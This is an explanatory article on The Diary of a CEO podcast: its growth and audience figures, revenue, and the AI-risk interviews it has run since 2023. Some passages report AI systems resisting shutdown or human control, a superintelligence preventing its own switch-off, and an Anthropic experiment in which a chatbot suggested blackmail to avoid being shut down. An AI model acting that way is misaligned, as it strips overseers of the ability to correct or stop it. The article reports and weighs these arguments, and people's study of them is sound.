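# The Diary of a CEO and the spread of AI risk arguments to a general audience

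## The show, its host and its audience

*The Diary of a CEO* is an interview podcast that the British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett has hosted since 2017. A typical episode is a single conversation of one and a half to two and a half hours. Bartlett's media company, FlightStory, releases it as video on YouTube and as audio on Spotify, Apple Podcasts and other services. The show started with business and has since moved into psychology, health, politics and technology. In June 2023 it ran its first long interview about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Its guests since then have included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the most prominent scientists warning about the technology. These interviews brought arguments that had circulated mainly among specialists to people who had come for advice on careers, health or relationships. Audience figures can indicate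 how many people heard the arguments, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

Guests use several terms loosely in those interviews. *AI risk* is the possibility that AI causes severe harm, which may mean human extinction, mass job loss, misuse by criminals or states, or the concentration of power in a few hands. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches people at most intellectual work, though guests who forecast its arrival may well have different systems in mind. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Someone can worry about one of these outcomes and not another, for example by expecting AGI to destroy millions of jobs but thinking that people will still be able to switch it off.

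### From diary to interview show

Bartlett was born in Botswana in 1992, grew up in Plymouth in south-west England, and left Manchester Metropolitan University after one lecture. In 2014 he and Dominic McGregor founded Social Chain, a social media marketing company, which both men left in 2020. In 2021 he joined *Dragons' Den*, a BBC programme on which entrepreneurs pitch to a panel of investors, and was then its youngest investor. He founded FlightStory in 2023. It now belongs to Steven.com, a holding company for his media businesses. He kept more than 90% of Steven.com after outside investors bought stakes in October 2025. Bartlett therefore controls the company that makes the show he presents, and that company publishes many of the figures about the show's audience.

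The first episode appeared on 29 September 2017. *Steven Bartlett started ‘The Diary of a CEO’ with a $100 microphone* (Sataua, 2026) describes Bartlett reading from his diary at two in the morning and trying to make sense of what he had written that week. He talked alone for five episodes and interviewed his first guest, the head of a web design agency, in the sixth. A FlightStory press release, carried by the podcast trade newsletter Podnews as *The Diary Of A CEO becomes the most-subscribed podcast* (2026), puts the audience for the early episodes at around 40 people, many of them friends.

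The show's name made more sense when Bartlett began by asking other people about their own diaries than it does now. Sataua traces the show's later range to those early conversations, which focused on what drove his guests and what made them insecure. Scientists who discuss AI on the show therefore appear in a format that grew out of personal confession and differs greatly from a panel debate or news interview.

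The show began releasing weekly full-length videos in 2020, during the pandemic, and added live events in 2021. By February 2026 it had reached 799 episodes. Its guests have included Michelle Obama, Kamala Harris and JD Vance. The health episodes attracted listeners but also caused problems for the show, including a 2024 BBC investigation into guests' medical claims. In October 2026 Bartlett interviewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who spoke Ukrainian through two human interpreters. FlightStory then used AI voice technology to release the interview in more than 20 languages, as it now does with every episode. It counted more than 7 million views in ten days.

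### What the audience figures count

A *subscriber* is an account that follows a YouTube channel. Following is free, and the account stays in the count whether or not its owner watches another episode. A *view* is a play counted by the platform. One person can add several views, and a viewer who gives up early can add as much to the total as one who stays for two hours. A *download* is a copy of an audio file that a podcast app fetches, often automatically, and some downloads are never played. A *chart rank* shows a show's position but not the size of the gap between it and the next show, and it depends on the country, period and measure the chart's compiler chose.

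One person can be counted several times across subscribers, views and downloads, so adding these figures together doesn't give the number of people in the audience. Someone who follows the channel, watches an interview on YouTube on two different evenings, and has a phone that automatically downloads the audio version may count as one subscriber, two views and one download.

Asking viewers to subscribe can also more than double the rate at which a show gains subscribers, even if its audience doesn't grow. *He started a podcast to meet billionaires* (Sataua, 2026) reports an experiment by the team behind *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani*, an Indian interview show. Without the request, it took 537 views to gain each new subscriber. When the team placed it immediately after an episode's trailer, it took only 232.

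### Growth

The show was already large in Britain before its recent surge. In 2022 it passed 10 million downloads in a month for the first time. Its YouTube channel grew from about 14.2 million subscribers on 29 December 2025 to 21.3 million on 1 November 2026, a rise of roughly 50% in ten months. Outsiders can check both subscriber figures because they come from YouTube's public counter. FlightStory took the earlier one from an Internet Archive copy of the page.

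FlightStory says the channel drew 1,030,987,725 views between 1 January and 30 October 2026, about 2.6 times the 399,059,197 it drew in the first ten months of 2025. The figures come from YouTube Studio, a private dashboard for channel owners, so outsiders cannot check them. Both totals cover every subject and every format, including Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. They do not show how many views went to videos about AI, or how much of the growth came from people watching whole interviews.

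Translation explains some of the increase in views. FlightStory attributes about 261 million of the 2026 views to audio tracks in languages other than English, led by Spanish and Russian. Even if the channel had had no such views in 2025, they would account for only about two-fifths of the increase, so the English-language audience must have grown a good deal too. The exact non-English share is uncertain because FlightStory's totals differ. It calculates 23.3% from 1,118,418,002 views to 31 October, which is 87 million more than its total to 30 October. The channel averaged about 3.4 million views a day in 2026, so the extra day cannot explain the gap, and the two totals presumably come from different reports in YouTube's software. Podnews' *Bartlett beats Rogan for most subscribed video podcast* (2026) gives the share as 26%, which matches 261 million divided by a round billion.

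The best available figures for a typical episode's audience come from Podscribe, a podcast measurement firm. It estimated an average of about 3.3 million downloads and views per episode in March 2026 and about 4.4 million in July, and ranked the show first in both months. These figures add downloads to views and may count the same person twice. FlightStory cites them in a list of the show's successes, so the two months may well be better than usual. Still, a few million plays per episode is a much better guide to the audience one guest can expect than a billion views spread over 87 new episodes, a large back catalogue and an unknown number of Shorts.

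### Beside Rogan and Shamani

Large podcasts are usually compared with *The Joe Rogan Experience*, the long-running American show hosted by the comedian and commentator Joe Rogan. On 1 November 2026, Bartlett's channel had 21.3 million subscribers and Rogan's had 21.2 million. YouTube rounds its public counts to three significant figures, so the real lead could have been anywhere from a few subscribers to nearly 200,000. FlightStory also compared only shows in YouTube's Top 100 podcast chart for the United States, so it could have left out an equally large channel with most of its viewers elsewhere.

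Within two weeks, Shamani's show had more subscribers than Bartlett's. On 13 November Podnews, in *Bartlett's crown snatched* (2026), put Shamani's show at 22.1 million subscribers, Bartlett's at 21.9 million and Rogan's at 21.1 million. By 1 December the three had 23 million, 22.3 million and 21.2 million, according to Boykin-Patterson (2026), in *Joe Rogan Dethroned on YouTube by Podcaster Half His Age*. Bartlett's channel had gained about a million subscribers in a month but lost first place.

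Other rankings put the shows in a different order. Spotify ranks podcasts by plays on its own service. Its *The Top Artists, Songs, Albums, Podcasts, and Audiobooks of 2025* (2025) lists the results for 2025, and *Spotify Wrapped 2026 Results Revealed* (Stern, 2026) reproduces those for 2026. Edison Research, an American polling firm, estimates how many weekly podcast listeners aged 13 and over each show reaches on any service. Its ranking for the third quarter of 2026 appeared in Podnews' *The Top 50 Podcasts in the US for Q4 2025* (2026), whose title has the wrong quarter. YouTube ranks podcasts each year by watch time in the United States.

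| Ranking | *The Diary of a CEO* | *The Joe Rogan Experience* | *Figuring Out with Raj Shamani* | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube subscribers, 1 December 2026 | 2nd | 3rd | 1st | Boykin-Patterson |
| Spotify, worldwide, 2025 | 2nd | 1st | outside top 10 | Spotify |
| Spotify, worldwide, 2026 | 2nd | 1st | outside top 10 | Stern |
| Spotify, United States, 2025 | outside top 10 | 1st | outside top 10 | Spotify |
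| Spotify, United States, 2026 | 6th | 1st | outside top 10 | Stern |
| Edison, US weekly reach, third quarter of 2026 | 16th | 1st | outside top 20 | Podnews |
| YouTube, US watch time, 2026 | outside top 2 | 2nd | outside top 2 | Boykin-Patterson |

Geography explains much of the disagreement. Shamani told Sataua that 22% of his audience is now outside India, up from roughly 3%, so most of it is still in India. Bartlett's show is strongest in Britain and some other English-speaking countries. The Independent reported that it beat Rogan to first place on Spotify in the UK in 2025, and it topped Apple's (2025) list of the most popular shows in New Zealand. In the United States it is one of many large shows, though it is rising, and Edison ranked it 20th in the second quarter of 2026.

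The remaining differences between the rankings come from how they are measured. *The MeidasTouch Podcast*, a political programme, led YouTube's American ranking by watch time but came 20th in Edison's survey, four places below Bartlett's show. Bowie (2025), in *Spotify's Top 50 UK Podcasts*, noticed the same kind of mismatch in Britain, where Spotify's list included titles that had never appeared in Edison's UK data. It is also unclear from outside Spotify how the company ranks shows. Podnews' *Spotify Wrapped* infers from a post about methodology that it ranks by total minutes listened, whereas Primetimer (2025) describes a count of people who stayed past two minutes or halfway through an episode. The difference matters because a ranking by minutes would favour shows with two-hour episodes.

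Together, the rankings support calling *The Diary of a CEO* one of the handful of largest interview podcasts in the world, but not the largest. Rogan's podcast clearly has a bigger American audience.

### How the show earns money

Bartlett forecasts that the show will bring in about $60 million in revenue in 2026, out of about $90 million for his wider media company. In 2021 he said the podcast's income was $1.2 million a year. These figures are Bartlett's own, and the forecast does not include profit. Sataua reports that he named brand partnerships, products his business owns and manufactures, subscriptions, memberships and events as sources of revenue.

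The podcast still carries advertising. In August 2022 the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled that Bartlett had promoted the meal-replacement firm Huel on the show without making clear enough that listeners were hearing an advertisement. Bartlett says he now prefers a small number of partners and that he approached the founders of about 70% of them himself.

He also says he turned down a large payment from a company that wanted him to take the show off YouTube and carry 12 advertisements, with little say over what they were. He told *Fortune* that 12 would be four times the current number, which implies about three. Rogan, by contrast, licenses his show to Spotify, which renewed the deal in October 2026 on terms similar to those of an earlier one worth an estimated $250 million, according to Reuters' *Spotify renews multiyear deal with podcaster Joe Rogan* (2026). Bartlett has no comparable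 guarantee from a platform. His income from sponsors, customers and members depends on people continuing to watch and listen, so FlightStory has a direct commercial reason to put every episode, whatever its subject, in front of as many people as it can.

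## The AI episodes and what the guests argued

Bartlett opened *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, released on 1 June 2023, by calling it probably the most important episode he had ever recorded and warning that it might leave people uncomfortable, upset or sad. He said he was publishing it anyway because avoiding a bad future had to start with a conversation. He then asked viewers to subscribe. The share of the channel's viewers who had not subscribed had fallen from 74% to 69% in two months, and he wanted to bring it down to 50%.

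The guest was Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Regular listeners already knew him as a grieving father and a writer on happiness when he gave the show's first long warning about AI. In an earlier interview he had talked about the death of his son, Ali, and Bartlett said that Apple users in the UK shared that interview more than any other podcast episode of 2022.

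Gawdat traced his alarm to a room of robot arms at Google X. Nobody had programmed the arms to grip objects. They tried, failed and recorded each failure, until one Friday an arm picked up a soft yellow ball. By Monday every arm could pick up every yellow ball. Gawdat concluded that the machines were sentient. That doesn't follow, because an arm can learn a grip by trial and error without experiencing anything. How quickly the arms learned matters more to the rest of his case.

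Gawdat's case consists of three developments he calls inevitable. AI development will continue, because no company or country trusts its rivals to stop. AI will become far smarter than people, by his estimate a billion times smarter by 2045. And bad things will happen, by which he chiefly meant that people would use AI to do harm, such as cutting jobs on a huge scale or stealing from banks. He put the chance of killer robots hunting people at zero. He also put the chance of two other routes to extinction at zero, at least for the next 50 to 100 years. In one, an AI removes oxygen from the air because it rusts the circuits, and in the other, an AI clears people off land it wants for data centres. He argued that humans would use AI to do something terrible to one another first. Most of the guests who followed held very different views.

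Gawdat wanted governments to tax AI businesses at 98% to slow the industry and support people who lost their work, and he wanted the public to protest in the streets. When Bartlett replied that developers would move to Dubai, Gawdat agreed. In the long term, he hoped for a fourth inevitable, that very intelligent machines would see that destroying things is stupid and refuse bad people's orders to kill. Until then, he thought, perhaps 1% of humanity could teach them good values by treating them well. This hope depends on intelligence making machines kind, and the computer scientists who later appeared on the show do not count on that.

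### The main interviews

The table omits some episodes, such as a debate about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) that the show released on the day Bartlett recorded his interview with Geoffrey Hinton.

| Date | Guest | Standing | Central claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023; again in summer 2025 and on 1 June 2026 | Mo Gawdat | Former chief business officer of Google X | In 2023: nobody will stop AI, and the chief danger is what people do with it |
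| 16 June 2025 | Geoffrey Hinton | Neural network pioneer and Nobel laureate | People will misuse AI, and a superintelligence may take over unless researchers can make it not want to |
| 4 September 2025 | Roman Yampolskiy | Computer scientist specialising in AI safety | Nobody can control a superintelligence |
| 27 November 2025 | Tristan Harris | Former Google design ethicist, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology | A winner-take-all race is driving companies towards a future most people would reject |
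| 4 December 2025 | Stuart Russell | Computer science professor at UC Berkeley | Developers must prove that their systems are safe |
| 18 December 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Computer science professor at the Université de Montréal, Turing Award winner | AI systems may resist human control, but a technical solution is possible |
| 4 May 2026 | Scott Galloway | Marketing professor at New York University | The predicted job collapse is marketing |
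| 13 July 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Former OpenAI researcher | Automated AI research calls for international regulation |
| 27 August 2026 | Ed Zitron | Technology writer | The AI industry is a bubble |

### Misuse and takeover

Hinton spent about 50 years developing neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, including ten at Google. In the *Diary of a CEO* episode *I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!* (2025), he separated the harm people could do by misusing AI from the harm a superintelligence could do if it decided it didn't need people. He thinks misuse accounts for most of the risks, including all of the short-term ones, but he talks mainly about a superintelligence taking over because so many people doubt that it could happen.

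Hinton describes fairly specific ways people could misuse AI. Someone with a grudge and a little knowledge of molecular biology could use it to design a virus, and a small cult might manage several for a few million dollars. A campaign with enough personal data could send each voter the message most likely to stop them from voting. Autonomous weapons would make it politically easier for large countries to invade small ones, because losing robots provokes fewer protests than losing soldiers. He worries enough about cyberattacks to have spread his family's savings across three Canadian banks.

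Job loss doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because an employer can need fewer staff without anyone misusing AI. Hinton's niece answers complaints to a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five, because a chatbot writes it and she checks it, so one person can do the work of five. Hinton accepts that this need not eliminate jobs where demand can grow. He says that if doctors became five times as efficient, people would happily use five times as much healthcare. But he thinks most jobs are not like that. He considers huge job displacement more likely than not, and he advises training as a plumber.

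Hinton's takeover argument starts with a difference between brains and digital neural networks. No two human brains have the same wiring, so people have to pass on what they know in sentences, at perhaps ten bits a second. Identical copies of a digital network can study different material and then average the strengths of their connections, which transfers trillions of bits a second. They can also outlive any particular machine if someone has stored those strengths. Hinton guessed that superintelligence would arrive in 10 to 20 years, though he allowed that it might take 50.

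He argued that such a system would have so many ways of getting rid of people that there is no point in listing them, and that safety would depend on its never wanting to. He compared present-day AI to a charming tiger cub, whose owner needs to be sure that it won't want to kill anyone when it grows up. The only example he could give of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, and that control took a great deal of evolution to produce. He often puts the chance that AI wipes people out at 10 to 20%, which he called a gut feeling.

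The hardware argument explains why machines might come to know far more than people, but not why they would want to take over. The tiger comparison doesn't help much here, because a computer program, unlike a tiger, isn't born with a predator's instincts.

### Whether anyone can control a superintelligence

Russell addresses that gap with what he calls the gorilla problem. He wrote the textbook from which many of today's AI executives learned the subject, and The Diary Of A CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) introduced listeners to his argument. Gorillas have no say in whether their species survives, because humans are more intelligent, and a superintelligence would put humans in the gorillas' position. For Russell the danger lies in competence, the ability to achieve a goal in the world, so a superintelligence would not need feelings to do this. Gawdat and Hinton, by contrast,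 both spent a good part of their interviews on machine consciousness, and Hinton believes that some current chatbots already have subjective experiences.

The trouble is choosing the goal. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got his wish, and starved. Russell applies the story to the greed of companies chasing AI's economic value, and also to the objectives people give machines, since a capable machine may pursue what people told it to do rather than what they meant. He told The Diary of a CEO that pulling the plug won't help, because a superintelligence would see the attempt coming and prevent it. It would have reason to do so even without malice or a predator's instinct, because a machine can't achieve any goal once it is switched off.

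Russell's remedy is to build AI whose only purpose is to further human interests and which starts out unsure what those interests are. That uncertainty gives it a reason to ask before acting and to let people stop it. Until developers can build such systems, he wants them to prove that the risk of extinction or loss of control is below one in 100 million a year, a standard he compares to the rules for nuclear power stations. A 1% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century would be 10,000 times that limit. Since the makers of current systems don't fully understand how they work, it's hard to see how anyone could prove the risk is that low, and in practice the rule would probably mean a long halt. Russell seems willing to accept one. He said he would press a button to pause AI progress for 50 years, and was leaning towards pressing one that stopped it for good.

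The Diary of a CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in 2010, and he has since published more than 100 papers on AI's dangers. He argues that people cannot control a superintelligence at all, so the only safe choice is not to build one. This is a very strong claim because he has to rule out every possible design, while Russell needs only one that works. But Russell's design would have to keep working indefinitely against a system cleverer than its designers, and if it failed, people might not survive to try again.

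Bengio agrees with Russell on this. His interview, *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!* (2025), covered AI agents that could develop goals people can't control and systems that resist shutdown. But he hopes for a technical solution, and he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build safe systems. Hinton's view falls between Bengio's and Yampolskiy's. He said the problem might be hopeless, but that it would be crazy for people to go extinct because they couldn't be bothered to try. At the end of the interview, he called himself agnostic.

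### The race

Finding a solution, if one exists, would take time and money, and Harris argues that the companies have every incentive not to spend them. He bases this view on the example of social media. As a product manager at Google in 2013, he circulated a slide deck of more than 130 pages about the industry's pursuit of attention, and he believes that anyone who knew the incentives then could have predicted much of the damage.

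In The Diary Of A CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that an advance in general intelligence helps every field in which people think for a living, whereas an advance in rocketry helps only rocketry. AI company leaders therefore believe that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an economic, scientific and military lead that nobody else can close. Each also believes that a rival with worse values may get there first. Compared with that prospect, job losses, rising energy prices and security risks seem minor to them.

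Harris says the companies' real target is an AI that can do AI research. OpenAI employed a few thousand people at the time, but with an automated researcher it could run 100 million copies, each reading papers, writing code and testing ideas. The improved AI would then do the next round of research faster. Kokotajlo focused his July 2026 interview on this possibility and presented a plan for international regulation. A purely national rule would face the problem Harris describes, because companies and governments outside it would keep racing.

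Part of Harris's case depends on what AI executives say in private, which he and Bartlett agreed is much darker than what they say in public. Harris has friends at the top of these companies. Bartlett usually hears second-hand, from a trusted friend who tells him what some unnamed chief executive said. Listeners cannot check any of it, though the argument about incentives does not depend on it.

The guests also disagree about whether anyone can slow the race. Hinton told The Diary of a CEO that he didn't believe the race would slow, because China would carry on if the United States stopped. Russell says that China regulates AI strictly and wants it mainly to raise productivity, not to reach AGI first. If he is right, the most common justification for racing is weak. The guests' requests of the public are more similar. Harris wants protest, Russell wants people to talk to their political representatives,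 and Hinton thinks ordinary people can do little except press governments to make companies work on safety.

### The machine or its owners

If AI always obeyed its owners, Yampolskiy's main worry would disappear, and so would much of Russell's and Bengio's. Harris's would get worse, since an obedient AGI would give its owner all the advantages he describes. Hinton shares both kinds of worry. AI takeover is his main subject, but he told The Diary Of A CEO that autonomous weapons would be dangerous even if they did exactly what their builders intended, and he complained repeatedly that companies have a legal duty to maximise profit.

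Gawdat goes further than any of them. He told The Diary Of A CEO that the biggest threat was "humanity in the age of the machines", and that people would be fine in the long run because the machines would be in charge. Yampolskiy also expects humans to lose control, but he fears the outcome that Gawdat thinks will save them. It is hard to see a policy that would satisfy both men.

### The sceptics

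Galloway and Zitron question whether the industry will do what it says it will do. The other guests mostly assume it will.

Galloway, who appeared in May 2026, calls the predicted job collapse marketing. An AI company that says its product will replace millions of office workers is also telling investors how large its market could be. This objection applies to Harris, who treats the companies' stated ambition to automate all mental work as evidence of where the economy is going. It also applies to an example Bartlett gave Hinton, of a chief executive who said AI agents had let him cut his company from just over 7,000 employees to 3,600, and who expected to reach 3,000 by the end of that summer. An employer explaining his own job cuts may prefer to credit better technology rather than admit he hired too many people.

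But a claim can be good marketing and also true. Hinton had retired from Google by the time he spoke to Bartlett, and he also predicts large job losses. His evidence is thin, though: his niece's letters, an article about graduates struggling to find work, and the argument that if a technology can do all routine mental work, people will have no new routine mental work to move into. The disagreement comes down largely to how many jobs resemble his healthcare example, where making the work cheaper means more of it gets done. If many do, Galloway's scepticism looks sound even if AI gets much better.

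Zitron criticizes the industry's finances. He calls AI a bubble, meaning that investors have put in far more than the business will ever earn back. That can be true of a technology that works, as it was of railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s, so his argument doesn't refute Hinton or Russell. It does bear on Harris's argument, because the race he describes depends on enormous investment and would presumably slow if the money stopped. In 2023, Gawdat had listed an economic crisis among the lucky outcomes because it would delay development, though he admitted that somebody would eventually start building again.

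### From 2023 to 2026

In the first AI episode, Gawdat and Bartlett spent more time on jobs, artificial companions, AI-generated music and whether it was a good time to have children than on extinction, which Gawdat raised mainly to dismiss. Extinction became a central subject in 2025, in the interviews with Hinton in June and Yampolskiy in September. Bartlett's interviews with Harris, Russell and Bengio then came out within three weeks of one another, and in these he and his guests discussed the AI companies' behaviour much more.

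Jobs came up throughout the episodes. Asked for the biggest threat to human happiness, Hinton named joblessness rather than an AI takeover, because people need to feel useful and a state-paid basic income wouldn't give them that. The show's notes for the Yampolskiy episode describe AI taking 99% of jobs. Russell said a universal basic income would be an admission of failure because it implies that people have no economic role left. He recommended therapy and coaching as careers for young people, while Hinton had suggested plumbing.

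In 2026 the podcast also began to cover the economics of the AI industry, and two of that year's four interviews in the table were with guests who doubt the industry's promises. The warnings continued as well. That summer Kokotajlo called on the show for international rules on automated AI research, and just over six weeks later Zitron called the whole industry a bubble.

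## How the episodes spread, and how their reach compares

People could learn what Roman Yampolskiy told Steven Bartlett on *The Diary of a CEO* in September 2025 without listening to the full episode. LADbible, a British entertainment and viral news site, wrote about the interview the day it came out, and Fortune (2025) followed five days later. The following May, the show re-released 37 minutes of the 90-minute conversation under a new title. Most people who relied on the articles or the shorter version would have encountered only part of his argument, usually the part about jobs.

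### Titles

FlightStory's titles for the AI episodes often include deadlines. In August 2025 it released Mo Gawdat's second AI interview as The Diary Of CEO's *Ex-Google Exec (Mo Gawdat) on AI* (2025), with a subtitle about 15 years of hell before heaven and the only five jobs that would remain. A month later, Yampolskiy's title also mentioned five remaining jobs, this time by 2030. The titles for Tristan Harris in November and Yoshua Bengio in December both included "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes". In June 2026 Gawdat returned in The Diary Of CEO's *You Only Have 3 Years Left Before This Hits!* (2026). Taken literally, the deadline had moved from late 2027 to mid-2029, but more likely the company was reusing a formula it thought attracted viewers.

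Few people outside computer science would recognise most of the guests' names, so the titles describe them by their credentials. The Diary Of A CEO called Bengio "Creator of AI". It has called Gawdat an "Ex-Google Officer", an "Ex-Google Exec" and a "Tech Whistleblower", and in 2023 it put "EMERGENCY EPISODE" at the start of his episode's title.

The same interview can have different titles on different services. On the podcast feed, The Diary Of A CEO introduced Stuart Russell as the man who wrote the book on AI, warned that 2030 might be the point of no return, and added "We've Been Lied To About AI!" The YouTube title was different. The podcast title for Yampolskiy's interview included "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" as well as the five jobs. Varying the titles is practical because podcast apps mainly show new episodes to people who already follow a show, whereas YouTube also recommends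 videos to strangers, who have little to go on except the title and thumbnail.

Bartlett is open about his liking for experiments. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Diary Of A CEO Founder Rejected A $100M Deal*, he said his team was willing to test more things than its competitors, and that anyone who understood the reality would think he was a psychopath. *The Diary of a CEO's secrets to failing correctly* (Granger, 2026) introduces Grace Miller, FlightStory's head of failure and experimentation. It is less clear how the company tests an episode title, how many versions it tries, and whether it keeps changing them after release.

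The effect of a title is easier to see on a much smaller channel. Drew Spartz, who makes AI safety videos for the YouTube channel Species, released one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", using a detail from deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. This is one creator's account of one success, and YouTube might have started recommending the video for some other reason. Still, it shows why a company that depends on views would put so much effort into its titles.

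### Extracts and translations

The Hinton video opens with just over two minutes of highlights, which are the first extracts many viewers see. In the first highlight, Bartlett tells Hinton that people call him the godfather of AI and asks what he would say to people about their career prospects. Hinton tells them to train as plumbers. The transcript from The Singju Post shows that the godfather remark began the interview and led to a conversation about neural networks. An editor had joined the remark to the careers question, which came from another part of the interview. Anyone who stopped after the highlights would have missed the exception Hinton makes for work such as healthcare.

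FlightStory also releases long extracts as separate episodes, under the label "Most Replayed Moment". In The Diary of a CEO's *AI Safety Expert Predicts The Next 20 Years!* (2026), Yampolskiy talks about which jobs AI might replace and what would happen to the idea of work. The notes for the original episode opened with a warning that AI could end humanity, then mentioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a possible third world war. The notes for the extract leave all of this out, but they include the question of whether it is too late to regain control and link to the full interview. The extract came out more than eight months after the original and gave people who had missed the interview a version mostly about employment.

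Another extract, summarised by Podcasts Distilled, includes the 98% tax that Gawdat proposed in 2023 and his claim that ChatGPT-4 knows more than any human, so it probably comes from that interview. Re-releasing extracts gives an old episode a new audience, but listeners may not realise how old the forecasts are.

Views of shorter clips are much harder to track, because both the show and other people post them on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube Shorts, and each copy has its own view count. Reliable counts for individual clips about AI are not available, so the number of people who know these interviews only from clips could be small or very large.

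Translation reaches people who mostly would not watch the English version. The most popular dubbed tracks in 2026 were Spanish and Russian, followed by German, Portuguese and French, according to FlightStory's figures in Podnews. Bartlett called translating every episode "an incredible unlock". Nearly a quarter of the channel's views in 2026 were on dubbed tracks, at least some of which presumably used AI-generated voices. FlightStory has not broken the figure down by subject, so the share for the AI interviews may differ.

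### Views of single episodes

The Hinton interview (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025) had 9.21 million YouTube views by 27 August 2025, about ten weeks after its release. That is more than double Podscribe's average of 4.4 million per episode for July 2026, although Podscribe's figure may cover a shorter period. The channel had about 12 million subscribers at the time, far fewer than it has now.

Other counts are less reliable. Several come from Diary of CEO Online, an unofficial fan site that published *The 15 Best Diary of a CEO Episodes* (2026).

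| Guest | Main subject | YouTube views | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Greene | Power and seduction | 18.4 million | February 2026 at the latest | Diary of a CEO Online |
| Roman Yampolskiy | AI | More than 14 million | Undated | The Diary Of A CEO fan site |
| Jordan Peterson | Personal development | 10.5 million | February 2026 at the latest | Diary of a CEO Online |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI | 9.21 million | By 27 August 2025 | The Diary Of A CEO |
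| Volodymyr Zelenskyy | War and politics | More than 7 million | About 1 November 2026 | Podnews |
| Giles Yeo | Dieting | 6.9 million | February 2026 at the latest | Diary of a CEO Online |
| Tony Robbins | AI | 4.5 million | February 2026 at the latest | Diary of a CEO Online |

The fan site's list omits Yampolskiy, who would have come second, and Hinton, who would have come fourth. No episode number on it is above 237, although the show had released 799 episodes when the list was last updated, so the counts for Greene, Peterson and Yeo may be years old and too low. The site also dates the Yampolskiy interview to January 2023, more than two and a half years early. Holistic News' *Superintelligence Will Destroy Humanity* refers to the interview's "millions of views" but gives no number.

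Dated view counts are not available for Gawdat, Harris, Russell, Bengio, Scott Galloway, Daniel Kokotajlo or Ed Zitron, so it is impossible to say whether AI episodes usually do better than others. Hinton and Yampolskiy had two of the show's biggest hits, but Greene's conversation about seduction was probably bigger than either. Robbins, a motivational speaker, drew about half Hinton's audience with an episode about AI, so the subject doesn't guarantee exceptionally high views.

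Speed is also hard to compare. Zelenskyy's episode passed 7 million views in ten days, while Hinton's took up to ten weeks to reach 9.21 million, but the channel was much larger and dubbed every episode by the time Zelenskyy's came out.

### Press reports

Fortune covered the 2-hour-36-minute Gawdat interview within two days of its release in August 2025. *AI is gutting workforces* (Burleigh, 2025) was built around Gawdat's view that the idea of AI creating jobs was "100% crap". Its headline was about chief executives who celebrate cutting staff without seeing that AI will replace them too.

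Burleigh added that Duolingo, Workday and Klarna had already cut staff or stopped hiring people. She also included Gawdat's view that human values are at fault, not AI, and his suggestion that AI should replace "evil" leaders. Fortune asked Gawdat for comment, but the article quotes no labour economist on whether the forecast is plausible.

Fortune's coverage also leaves out a good deal. In a transcript on The Singju Post, apparently of the same interview, Gawdat says that many current wars are a way to use up weapons so that manufacturers can replace them. Bartlett objects that manufacturers cannot decide to go to war. Fortune includes none of this. Its readers got a clearer argument about work, and Gawdat may have seemed more cautious to them than he did on the show.

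Press coverage of Yampolskiy's interview also focused more on jobs than on extinction. LADbible reported his prediction of 99% unemployment and included his qualification that a technology can exist long before people adopt it. His example was the video phone, which existed in the 1970s, decades before the iPhone made it common. Fortune presented the 60 to 80 hours a week that people would have free as a benefit. A month after its first article, LADbible published another about his prediction, in the same interview, that artificial general intelligence would probably arrive by 2027.

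These articles brought his forecasts to people who may never watch a long podcast. But they added no evidence, and a reader who saw the 99% figure in several places might easily think several experts had arrived at it.

### Other channels and paid campaigns

Campaign groups have struggled to reach an audience this large on their own. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns about the danger of AI escaping human control, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of Hank Green's science channel, SciShow, and that episode got 1.8 million views. The Hinton interview had about five times as many views as either.

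Other groups are also paying to reach existing audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, supports experienced creators on condition that 60% of what they make during the programme is about AI's effects on society. One participant had previously posted about romance novels. Bartlett's guests have a similar advantage, since much of his audience first came for other subjects.

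Other hosts also bring AI risk arguments to a general audience. Green has published unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence could eradicate humanity. Joe Rogan has a larger American audience than Bartlett, so the same guest would presumably reach more American listeners on his show.

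Specialist channels can occasionally match the big shows. Species has a little over 300,000 subscribers, but its video about the Anthropic experiment drew slightly more views than the Hinton interview had by August 2025. That depended on YouTube recommending the video to non-subscribers, and Spartz's experience before he changed the title suggests that this is unusual.

View counts are a crude way to compare these videos, because a play of a short sponsored video and a play of a 90-minute interview both count as one. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, try to solve this by estimating "quality-adjusted viewer minutes":

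views × video length × share watched × quality of audience × fidelity of message × alignment of message

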